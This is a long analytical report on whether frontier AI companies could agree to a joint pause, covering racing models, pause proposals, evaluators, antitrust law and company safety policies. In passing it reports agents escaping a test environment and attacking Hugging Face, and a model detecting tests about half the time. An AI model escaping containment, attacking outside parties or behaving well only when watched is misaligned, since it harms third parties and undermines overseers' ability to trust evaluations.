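A pause is also harder to sustain when more companies take part. Suppose several equal companies share a prize each round by holding back. If one cheats, it takes the whole prize for that round, and nobody gets anything afterward. Holding back is worthwhile only if companies are patient enough, meaning that they value a payoff next round at no less than a certain fraction of the same payoff now. That fraction is 0.5 with two companies, 0.8 with five and 0.9 with ten, because each has a smaller share to protect while the prize for cheating stays the same. It also becomes more likely that at least one rival will cheat. If each company is independently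 95% likely to keep its word, a company with one rival can be 95% sure that nobody else will cheat, but a company with nine rivals can be only 63% sure.

A pause in frontier AI would be easier to agree on because only a few companies would have to take part. But the current leaders are very close, and Askell and her colleagues expect cooperation to be harder when that is so, because a company could take the lead through a small breach of the agreement.

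Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary paper written with AI assistance, is much more pessimistic about repetition. He says it sustains cooperation only if players are patient, the game never ends and everyone can observe everyone else's actions perfectly, and he thinks AI development fails these tests. Requiring perfect observation is too strict, since under the figures above cooperation is still possible when discovery takes several rounds, but the condition that the game continues is harder to dismiss.

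### If one lead could be permanent

A threat to race in future does not deter a company that expects to have won by then. If cheating on a pause gave a company a lead so large that rivals could never catch up, perhaps because its AI systems had begun to build better ones, the company would gain the reward for cheating in every later round and never suffer the punishment.

With the payoffs in the first table, if one act of cheating has more than a 37.5% chance of winning for good, the cheat's average result in later rounds is better than the reward for restraint. Above that limit, no amount of patience is enough to prevent cheating, because giving more weight to later rounds only adds to the reason to cheat.

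In 2019, Askell and her colleagues thought AI development might be a perpetual race to stay ahead, which would give companies good reason to build trust. But they noted that very rapid progress could make it more like a game played once. *To regulate or not* (2019) makes the same distinction in its model, where a race with more steps ends further in the future and teams that skip safety precautions move faster.

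So far AI has looked like the perpetual kind, with leads that last months, but some companies expect the next few years to be different. Anthropic has said that AI may be approaching the ability to build its own successors. A company that believed this could decide that the next round was the last one that mattered, and break an agreement it had kept until then. The prospect that AI may soon improve itself is often used to argue for a pause, but it also makes a voluntary pause harder to keep.

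### Hostility, secrecy and the number of teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety a team would give up to win a one-time race to build AI. Each team has some level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

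A team gets 1 if it succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity", a number from 0 (the team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster). Commercial stakes enter the model through enmity. A company that would go bankrupt if a rival won has high enmity, while one with a profitable advertising business or a large shareholding in the rival has less.

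In the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, when no team knows any team's skill, including its own, each chooses a safety level equal to the range of skill divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams, up to a maximum of 1. With a skill range of 1 and full enmity, two teams choose safety of 0.5 and five choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. Halving the enmity lowers these chances to zero and 60%. Armstrong and his co-authors therefore suggest building trust, sharing discoveries or merging teams. OpenAI made a similar promise in a 2018 statement, quoted by Askell and her colleagues, that it would stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that came close to building general AI before OpenAI did.

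Surprisingly, disaster can be more likely in the model when teams know more about their own and each other's skill. With two teams, full enmity and a skill range of 2, the chance of disaster is zero if nobody knows anyone's skill, 33% if each team knows its own, and 42% if everyone knows everyone's. A leader that sees a rival just behind takes more risks to stay ahead. At lower enmity, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's skill than only their own. Adding teams can also reduce the danger when each knows only its own skill and skill matters a great deal, because a weak team that took risks is then less likely to win.

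Armstrong and colleagues describe a single race to a finishing line, in which teams decide how careful to be but cannot stop or punish anyone. The model is more useful for understanding how competition weakens precautions than for judging whether companies could agree to pause.

### Models in which companies can stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh, economists at MIT and Columbia, model two firms that develop a technology until each decides to stop for good. Development risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits, and the risk disappears once both have stopped. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, both stop no later than the point where the percentage gain in a firm's profits from a little more progress falls below the added chance of disaster.

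Rivalry delays that point considerably. In one example, each firm's market share can depend on how good its technology is. When technology has no effect on market share, the firms stop after about 1.0 units of time. When it has a fairly strong effect, they may go on until about 3.5. As in the worked example, the result depends on how readily customers switch, and multiplying every profit by the same amount does not change it.

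If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, racing until disaster can become self-enforcing, because the first firm to stop may wait a long time for the other to follow. When each firm thinks the other is quite likely to be a type that never stops, both race until disaster in every possible outcome. Faster detection usually helps, but at middling levels of trust it can first make matters worse by encouraging each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

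Their second model is closer to what AI executives now propose. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can slow down, pause and restart while safety research advances at a steady speed. The danger depends on how far the leading firm is ahead of safety research. The firms care only about profit, and either can race at any time.

Whether racing or keeping pace with safety is stable depends on the rate of disaster that racing brings. In one example, safety advances at half the firms' top speed, and a firm's profits rise at a rate of 2 with its own progress and fall at a rate of 1 with its rival's. Below a disaster rate of 0.5, only racing is stable. Between 0.5 and 1, both are stable. Above 1, permanent racing is no longer stable, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

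That last result differs from the payoff tables, where pausing alone never helps, because in the tables either company can cause the disaster by itself. In this model only the leader's progress creates danger, so a leader that slows down creates a period of safety that lasts until its rival catches up. That assumption would be roughly true of a company far in front, but much less so of several that are almost level.

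In the middle range, a firm's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. In one example, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. That small loss is enough to make it race, although both firms would earn more if both kept pace with safety. They can hold each other to this by threatening to race permanently after any breach. The threat works if and only if each firm earns at least as much when both keep pace with safety as when both race.

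Such an agreement can still be possible when competition is fierce. If a rival's progress lowers a firm's profits at a rate of 1.5 instead of 1, the disaster rate at which pacing becomes possible falls from 0.5 to 0.25, assuming the disaster rate doesn't depend on how far the leader's progress exceeds what is safe. When each firm's gains come mostly at the other's expense, the two gain little overall from racing, so they lose less if both slow down. This supports the hopeful reading of the worked example, in which most of the cost of a pause disappeared when every company paused.

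The model makes pacing easier in some respects by assuming that there are only two companies, that they agree about the danger, and that safety research advances at the same speed whatever they do. But it also assumes that the companies ignore all harm to anyone else, and Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier if companies took that harm into account.

Whether the agreement holds also depends on how quickly firms can detect a breach. AI companies often have stronger models internally than the ones they sell, so a rival may notice a breach only when the new model is released. If safety advances at half of top speed, a firm that secretly races for six months gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before anyone can respond. In the middle range of danger, if the disaster rate can never climb too high, the agreement holds only up to a certain detection delay. If detection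 takes longer, a firm benefits from racing secretly even though its rival will find out.

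## What could hold competing AI companies to a joint pause

If every frontier AI company stopped training at once, customers would have no better model to switch to, and most of the cost of stopping would disappear. The argument's fourth premise is that the companies cannot arrange this. In 2026 several of their leaders publicly supported slowing down together. By December two companies had agreed to let outside evaluators in, but the industry had not announced a joint pause.

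### What an agreement would need

In June 2026 Anthropic's research institute wrote that the company expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. DigiconAsia reports that Anthropic treated this as a kind of arms control problem. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes some of Anthropic's conditions. Well-resourced companies in several countries would have to stop on the same terms and settle "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates".

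Adding the need for a penalty, a workable agreement has five parts:

- The companies name an activity to stop, clearly enough that everyone would recognise a breach.
- Each company can check, fairly quickly, that the others have stopped.
- A company that breaks the agreement loses something.
- The agreement covers every competitor close enough to take the lead.
- Everyone knows in advance what will end it.

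The Berg letter defined the activity to be paused, appealed to the whole field and set a condition for ending the pause, but it provided for no inspections or penalties. The biologists may have managed without them partly because scientists earned credit by publishing, and publishing a forbidden experiment would have revealed the breach. An AI company could train a stronger model in secret, use it internally and profit from it later, so inspections and penalties matter more.

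The activity to be paused is also harder to specify for AI. Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. Later the developer uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for doing tasks well. After an accident in the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning. In November Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model but continued small-scale research, as Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期* (2026) reports. An agreement that covered only one of these stages would leave its members free to continue the other.

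### What companies and their staff proposed

The employees who signed the July petition "Pacing the Frontier" wanted governments to make a slowdown possible, but left open when to use it. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reproduces their warning that AI companies might be close to automating their own research, and that the systems' abilities could then outgrow anyone's understanding or control. The signatories thought society might need "the option to buy time", but that competitive pressure discouraged both companies and countries from slowing down alone. Fortune (2026) quotes their request that the US government back an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. According to Axios, Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording.

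On 12 September Amodei made a more detailed proposal. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for acting now. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in July OpenAI had lost control of a large group of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves. About 1,200 of them escaped from a test environment, and hundreds attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Amodei thought a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of that time were too weak to show the failures that researchers need to study. An extra year or two now, he argued, could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

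1. Each frontier AI company gives outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's. They check that it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed itself to this step whatever its rivals did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Some of this would need government support because it is legally difficult.
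3. The United States and other democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can while taking the difficulty of checking compliance seriously.

He added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, the essay includes a full pause only as the last of four levels of possible agreement with China. The first level is a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons.

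Altman, Musk and Hassabis all expressed support the same day. Altman also promised to give evaluators employee-level access at OpenAI. Musk replied only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the full plan. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, the New York legislator Alex Bores had pointed a few days earlier to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states.

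Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not join them. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* reports his view that companies already have a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour, because consumers will never buy a dangerous product. He distinguished refusing to build better cars from refusing to sell faster ones until they are safe. His argument is strongest when a product harms the customer, and much weaker for an accident like the one in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked an outside company during a test.

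On 29 September executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that they promised to monitor their systems' abilities, check whether the systems follow human intentions, and work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord covers more companies than Amodei's first step, including Meta, but its pledges to check the systems would not by themselves slow any company down.

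Amodei returned to the subject on 30 November and proposed five principles for legislation. The most specific would require a company to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and a public authority could extend the wait. The authority could also block training or release if a model fell short of safety standards. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait itself.

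The waiting period would meet more of the five requirements than anything the companies had agreed among themselves. It applies to a named activity, has an end date and could cover every US company near the frontier. Evaluators would check compliance, and an authority would enforce it. But it would halt only one use of a new model, and it would require a law.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement in June, unless he was thinking of a longer or more general halt. His reasons had little to do with revenue: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the technology promises great benefits, and he believes that companies can build it safely. If he would decline a joint pause even with reliable partners, Anthropic's doubt that its rivals would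 keep their word is not the only obstacle.

### The evaluators now in place

Evaluators from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, began working inside Anthropic in October. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that six researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic staff may speak to them as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. It can require METR to remove details in narrow categories fixed beforehand, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified.

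On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi describes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A team of six will work within OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, but not merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. thezvi praises the choice of evaluators but concludes that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise of employee-level access.

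Amodei argues that a company can draw rivals into a "race to the top", because job candidates prefer responsible employers, which other companies then copy. The evaluators give his theory partial support. Altman matched Anthropic's promise within a day, but OpenAI's arrangement two months later was weaker.

The evaluators' independence is also in dispute. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for its work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators has publicly opposed such ties. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* also objects to METR. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but some of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker whose co-founder now works at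 Anthropic and is married to its president.

Evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. If staff are afraid to speak, evaluators could learn of a secret training run too late to protect the companies that had paused.

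### Checking that training has stopped

A data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering customers' questions. The New Indian Express compares this with the 1963 nuclear test ban, which covered tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left out underground tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance. Later agreements capped missiles, which satellites could count, but there is no comparable way to measure how fast AI is improving itself.

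Access to the companies' internal operations would help enforce a pause more than it would help enforce a limit on how fast they advance. On ChinaTalk's podcast *ModelTalk*, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier. If he is right, companies could argue endlessly about whether one of them was advancing too fast. It is easier to establish whether a company has started a large training run, because such a run occupies a great many chips for a long time and many employees are likely to know about it.

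METR has access to Anthropic and an agreement with OpenAI, so in principle it could tell each company that the other had stopped. Its present assignment is to judge whether models and safety practices are sound, so it would need a different one to verify a pause. Six people may be far too few for that broader job. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that a team of this size cannot audit a frontier AI company, and that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. A small team might still notice a major training run, but it would have more trouble spotting a series of small experiments that together achieved much the same result.

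Deciding when to resume may be harder than detecting a breach. If the agreement ended once models passed safety tests, everyone would have to trust those tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that results often reveal little about how models behave outside the test. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI's Astra detected about half the time that researchers were testing it, so it might have behaved well only because it was being tested. A fixed end date avoids this problem, but the companies might then restart with the danger unchanged. The biologists set a condition for resuming and also planned a meeting.

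### Competition law

The biologists were rivals who agreed to hold back work, but unlike AI companies, they had no customers who could complain of a reduced supply. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on agreements between competitors, forbids those that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms, but they condemn a few kinds whatever the justification. Agreements to limit output are a standard example. Felstead, a competition lawyer by training, warns that a joint pause has the same form because competitors agree to stop developing and releasing products.

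Safety might not be a defence against an antitrust claim. An association of engineers argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public because such bidding would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an assault on the Sherman Act's basic policy, which rests on the assumption that competition produces better results.

The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies bind themselves. In *Coordinated Pausing*, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose that developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models. They all resume once the danger has been investigated and the models meet agreed safety thresholds. The proposal has four versions, and Felstead's analysis suggests a different risk for each:

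| Version | Why developers would pause | Risk under US competition law |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure, with each company deciding for itself | Small, because the companies have no agreement |
| Joint agreement | The companies promise one another to pause under set conditions | High, because a court might condemn the agreement outright |
| Shared auditor | One auditor tests all the models, and a failure by any of them triggers the pause | Lower than for a direct agreement, but still substantial |
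| Legal requirement | The law demands tests and pauses | Largely removed |

Inspections, notices and penalties would make a private agreement more likely to hold. They would also help a plaintiff prove that the agreement existed.

Even public support for slowing down has led to a lawsuit. On 18 September four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the executives' replies to Amodei were part of an illegal agreement. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports their claim that slower progress would reduce the value of paid subscriptions. The subscribers do not object to a company slowing down alone, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. They may find it difficult to prove that general statements of support amounted to a deal, since nobody had publicly promised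 to stop any particular work.

Specialists disagree about the law. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's competition division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output in the long run and are lawful. John Bergmayer of the campaign group Public Knowledge thinks the companies chose their words badly. He says they could have emphasised joint work on safety procedures and let slower releases follow as a side effect.

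European law poses a similar risk. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on cleaner exhausts and then agreed not to exceed the legal requirements. Like a pause, that was an agreement not to improve a product. The case is an imperfect guide, though, because the carmakers' agreement left the public with dirtier air, while a pause would be meant to protect people.

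The US government could remove much of the difficulty. Amodei asked it for a "narrow waiver" covering certain conversations about safety, while Altman said the companies could begin without one. Holland & Knight says an existing law on joint research offers only partial protection. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened a public inquiry into collaboration between competitors, and several respondents have asked them to protect safety work. But new guidelines or a promise not to prosecute would still leave companies exposed to lawsuits from private parties and from state attorneys general, who do not have to follow federal policy. Felstead thinks legislation would be the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

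David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, has called the request for an exemption from competition law a pretext for building a cartel. His hostility makes a waiver from this administration unlikely, so competition law is a serious obstacle to a formal agreement, even if every company wants to pause.

### Competitors outside the agreement

An agreement among American companies would leave out developers in China and elsewhere. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind American ones. If Chinese companies kept their current pace while American companies stopped training for three months, they would still be three or four months behind. After a six-month pause, they would be almost level.

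This simple calculation probably overstates how fast Chinese developers would catch up. They learn from American models and can copy methods that have already worked. ChinaTalk estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help. As they approached the leaders, they would have less to copy and would have to solve more problems themselves. They are also short of chips.

The form of restraint also matters. If American companies kept training but held new models back for six months longer, Chinese companies would get them to copy about six months later, and the gap might hardly change. A limit on computing power or on automated research would use up part of the American lead, but ChinaTalk considers it unlikely to eliminate it. These estimates depend on how much followers gain by copying, which nobody can measure precisely. Still, they suggest that a pause of a few months could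 work without China's participation, but one lasting years probably could not.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder for an agreement to cover because a developer cannot recall copies that other people already have. It could still ask developers not to train or release stronger ones. Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month lag leaves less time than ChinaTalk's figures do. A company that paused might lose customers to a cheap downloadable model as well as to a large foreign rival.

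Chinese state media have objected to Amodei's plan because it would set terms before inviting China to join. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes China Daily's complaint that a global framework without China "is not quite global". Amodei wants the United States to keep its lead through chip export controls while also seeking cooperation, and China has little reason to accept a pause that would hold it in second place.

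### The suspicion that incumbents would profit

Some critics think a slowdown would benefit the leading companies. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) accuses Anthropic's Amodei of trying to raise his rivals' costs. Anthropic accepts outside evaluators voluntarily, then asks governments to impose them on everyone else. The American Conservative argues that strict rules would crush new companies, because only rich, established ones could afford to comply.

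In August, Fortune (2026) reported Amodei's response to this kind of criticism: Anthropic tries hard to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and favour smaller competitors, and many rules it has supported exempted companies with low revenue or spending. His November principles likewise cover only companies at or near the frontier. These exemptions partly answer the objection, but a small company that grew quickly would eventually face the same rules.

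The cartel charge is also hard to reconcile with the argument that pausing is too expensive. A cartel holds together when its members earn more by limiting competition than by competing. If a joint pause would be as profitable as these critics believe, the companies' commercial stakes would also give them a reason to agree to one, though they could still be tempted to cheat, as cartel members often are.

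During a training pause, companies could still compete for customers by cutting prices on existing models, so they would not earn all the usual profits of a cartel. They would save money on training and face less pressure from new products, but they would lose the growth that investors had expected. Whether they gained overall would depend on how long the pause lasted and how many customers went to companies that had not joined it.

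The suspicion matters even if it is wrong, because governments would have to approve a waiver and the public would have to tolerate it. The AI executives asking for trust have a far larger and more visible financial interest than Stanford had in its patent application.

### Who could do what NIH did

NIH could refuse a grant without losing money, and its advisers understood the research. Nobody in frontier AI has both of these advantages.

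Investors could refuse to buy new shares or sell those they hold. At Anthropic, the founders' votes and large cash reserves limit this threat. Funds that own shares in several AI companies have some reason to prefer a joint pause to a pause by one, since they lose less when customers only move between companies they have invested in. They would still lose expected growth. There is little evidence of how investors would react. Anthropic's shares rose 5% on the day it announced the delay to its next model, according to CNBC figures in *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), but one day's movement after a volatile first week is weak evidence of how they would react to a longer pause.

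Lenders have a stronger reason to be cautious, because they receive fixed interest however well a company does but could lose their money in a disaster. They could make safety conditions part of a loan. But a long pause would also worry them, because the company might default. They would probably find it easier to require outside audits than a halt.

Suppliers of chips and computing capacity come closest to NIH's position, because nobody can train a frontier model without them. Nvidia or a large cloud company could refuse to serve a developer that broke an agreement. But suppliers earn money when developers expand. Google and SpaceXAI both supply Anthropic and compete with it, so if either cut it off in the name of safety, people would reasonably suspect another motive. Their contracts might not allow it, and a joint refusal by several suppliers could create a new problem under competition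 law. Google designs its own chips, so a supplier would have less hold over it. Cloud companies might be more useful for checking compliance, since they know how much capacity each customer uses.

Insurers could refuse to cover a company that broke the pause, or charge it more. This would do little to deter a company that already warns investors that a catastrophe might be uninsurable. It would matter much more if the law required companies to have insurance before training or releasing a model. Amodei's proposed legislation would leave companies liable for damage caused by carelessness even if they had followed the AI rules, which would give insurers a reason to examine those companies closely.

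Large customers could write safety terms into their contracts, and the largest provide enough of Anthropic's revenue to influence the company. But most customers want models that are both safe and better than last year's, and a customer that insisted on a pause would have to accept an older model than it might otherwise buy. Customers are therefore more likely to demand tests and secure systems, as drug companies' neighbours did in the 1970s, than a pause in training.

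Governments have the most power, and the US government has already used some of it. In June its export controls led Anthropic to withdraw two models for several weeks. Fortune's July article also reports that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers after officials found that its capabilities were similar to those of Anthropic's models. These actions affected releases, but a law could also give an authority power over training. Such a law would add the penalty missing from the companies' own proposals and bind American companies that refused to join voluntarily.

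It is unclear whether the US government wants to hold AI companies to a joint pause. President Trump has rejected calls for regulation, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says the United States cannot pause because China will not. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thinks they could pass a bill but expects the White House to be unreceptive. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further than Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control.

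AI companies that expected Congress to pass a ban might agree beforehand to a temporary halt with clear terms. Fear of harsher rules from Congress similarly influenced the biologists at Asilomar. The threat of legislation is weaker while the president opposes regulation, because he could veto the bill, and Congress would need a two-thirds majority in each house to override him.

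## What AI companies did when restraint cost them money, 2023–2026

None of the leading AI companies paused after the open letter of March 2023 asked them to stop training more powerful models for at least six months. In 2026, with far more money at stake, OpenAI halted parts of its training twice and shelved a model it had planned to sell, and Anthropic delayed training its next model. Restraint evidently did not shrink steadily as the sums grew, although the models had also become more dangerous. Earlier that year, however, Anthropic had withdrawn a promise to pause regardless of what its rivals did.

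### Safety promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version in force from May of that year, still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The policy set out capability levels and the protections each required. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic promised to pause development and release if it could not put those protections in place before its models reached the next level. The promise did not depend on what competitors did, but Anthropic could rewrite the policy and had warned that it might if other developers made no similar commitments.

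Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* on 24 February 2026. The new version separates the steps the company will take regardless of its rivals from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it declines to promise that Anthropic will follow those recommendations alone. It cites a collective action problem. If one developer stopped to improve its safeguards while others carried on without them, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not yet happened but seemed likely enough to prepare for. The company apparently gave up its earlier promise before keeping it had cost very much.

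Anthropic's stated reason concerns safety rather than revenue and may well be sincere, but it also supports the choice that costs Anthropic least. A company that continues because its rivals will also gives those rivals the same excuse.

By July 2026 Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* contained a much narrower promise. In an appendix, the company promises to delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control. The promise applies only if Anthropic has built or is about to build a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the February wording, a "highly capable" model is one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one year.

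Leads in frontier AI have lasted only months, so Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence that no rival is close behind. The promise also applies when a pause would cost the least money, because a company well ahead of its rivals would lose few customers by waiting. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances too, but this does not commit it to pause.

The policy makes it harder for Anthropic to use its rivals as an excuse without anyone noticing. If it decides to go ahead largely because other companies' models would pose much the same danger anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. Normally, only the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy have to approve it. The report must also compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with its competitors'.

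Anthropic keeps a separate list of safety goals, which it calls ambitious but not binding. It admits that work on them can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities". By April it had met two of the goals. It had launched some ambitious research projects and finished an internal report on how it might improve its safeguards by changing how long it keeps data. Neither seems to have required it to hold back a product.

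OpenAI's exception for less careful competitors dates from 2025. Google DeepMind's February 2025 safety framework contained a similar condition, under which its adoption of some protections might depend on whether others in the field adopted them. All three companies have left themselves a way to do less if their rivals do less, which broadly fits the argument from commercial stakes. However, these written policies are only a partial guide to what the companies would do, and OpenAI acted more cautiously in the summer of 2026 than its exception would suggest.

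### OpenAI's first pause

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped several kinds of work and restarted them at different times. Its own accounts, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), describe four:

- OpenAI stopped running frontier models on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It restored a more limited way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining work case by case.
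- It stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, for two weeks.
- It held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.
- It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

Fortune (2026) reports that smaller-scale training and work on products for customers continued. OpenAI also kept selling its existing models. It later acknowledged that the pause had not halted all research.

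The attack was only part of the reason. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, which played no part in the attack, might be dangerously good at hacking. The company told reporters that it was tightening its standards generally as models improved, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It evidently did not regard the pause as a change of direction, since at the same briefing its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke of "an incredible feeling of urgency" to advance the technology and prepare for similar development elsewhere.

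OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. We can make a rough estimate using the imaginary company from the earlier example of a three-month pause. If a two-week pause delayed its growth by two weeks and drove no customers away, the company would lose about $2.3 billion in the first year, or 2.5% of its revenue. The true cost to OpenAI could be lower, because its researchers may have caught up later, or higher, because the security work also delayed Astra's release.

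The precautions that followed may cost as much each year as the pause did. OpenAI now uses automated systems to watch its most capable models during training and testing that involves tools. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to stop the activity. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it watches. If the imaginary company spent $1 billion a month running these models, monitoring would add $200 million a month, or $2.4 billion a year, about as much as it lost in the two-week pause. A company that accepted this expense indefinitely would be paying to continue its work safely, as drug companies did when they built secure laboratories, and would not have to give its rivals time to catch up.

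### The launch of Astra

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, six days after it restarted its largest reinforcement learning run. The company had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks. It had also concluded that Astra crossed the "Critical" threshold in its safety framework. This meant that the model, with the right tools and access, could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

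OpenAI sold Astra but restricted its most dangerous abilities. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work, and OpenAI planned to extend access to more people who defend computer systems. Everyone else would get a version that refused such requests. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disguised or manipulative requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI warned customers that the safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks that had little to do with security. Presumably some customers would be annoyed enough to switch to another company's model.

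The first release went only to selected organisations, but *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI promised other paying customers access "in the coming days". Safety was not the only reason for the limited launch. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that it would also give the company time to add computing capacity, because Astra was a very large model. A company short of chips can restrict access to a new product without giving up many sales.

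Anthropic had done something similar with Mythos, its own model with strong hacking abilities. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compares the two releases and describes OpenAI as trying to regain the initiative in the AI race. Restricting a few dangerous uses costs a company much less than holding back the model, because it can still sell everything else the model can do. The restrictions also protect the company from blame for a customer's cyberattack.

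The summer's delays may have hurt OpenAI's position. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) judged that OpenAI's releases had fallen behind the "breakneck pace" of its rivals and of developers whose models anyone can download. It gave no estimate of lost sales, and OpenAI may have been slower for other reasons.

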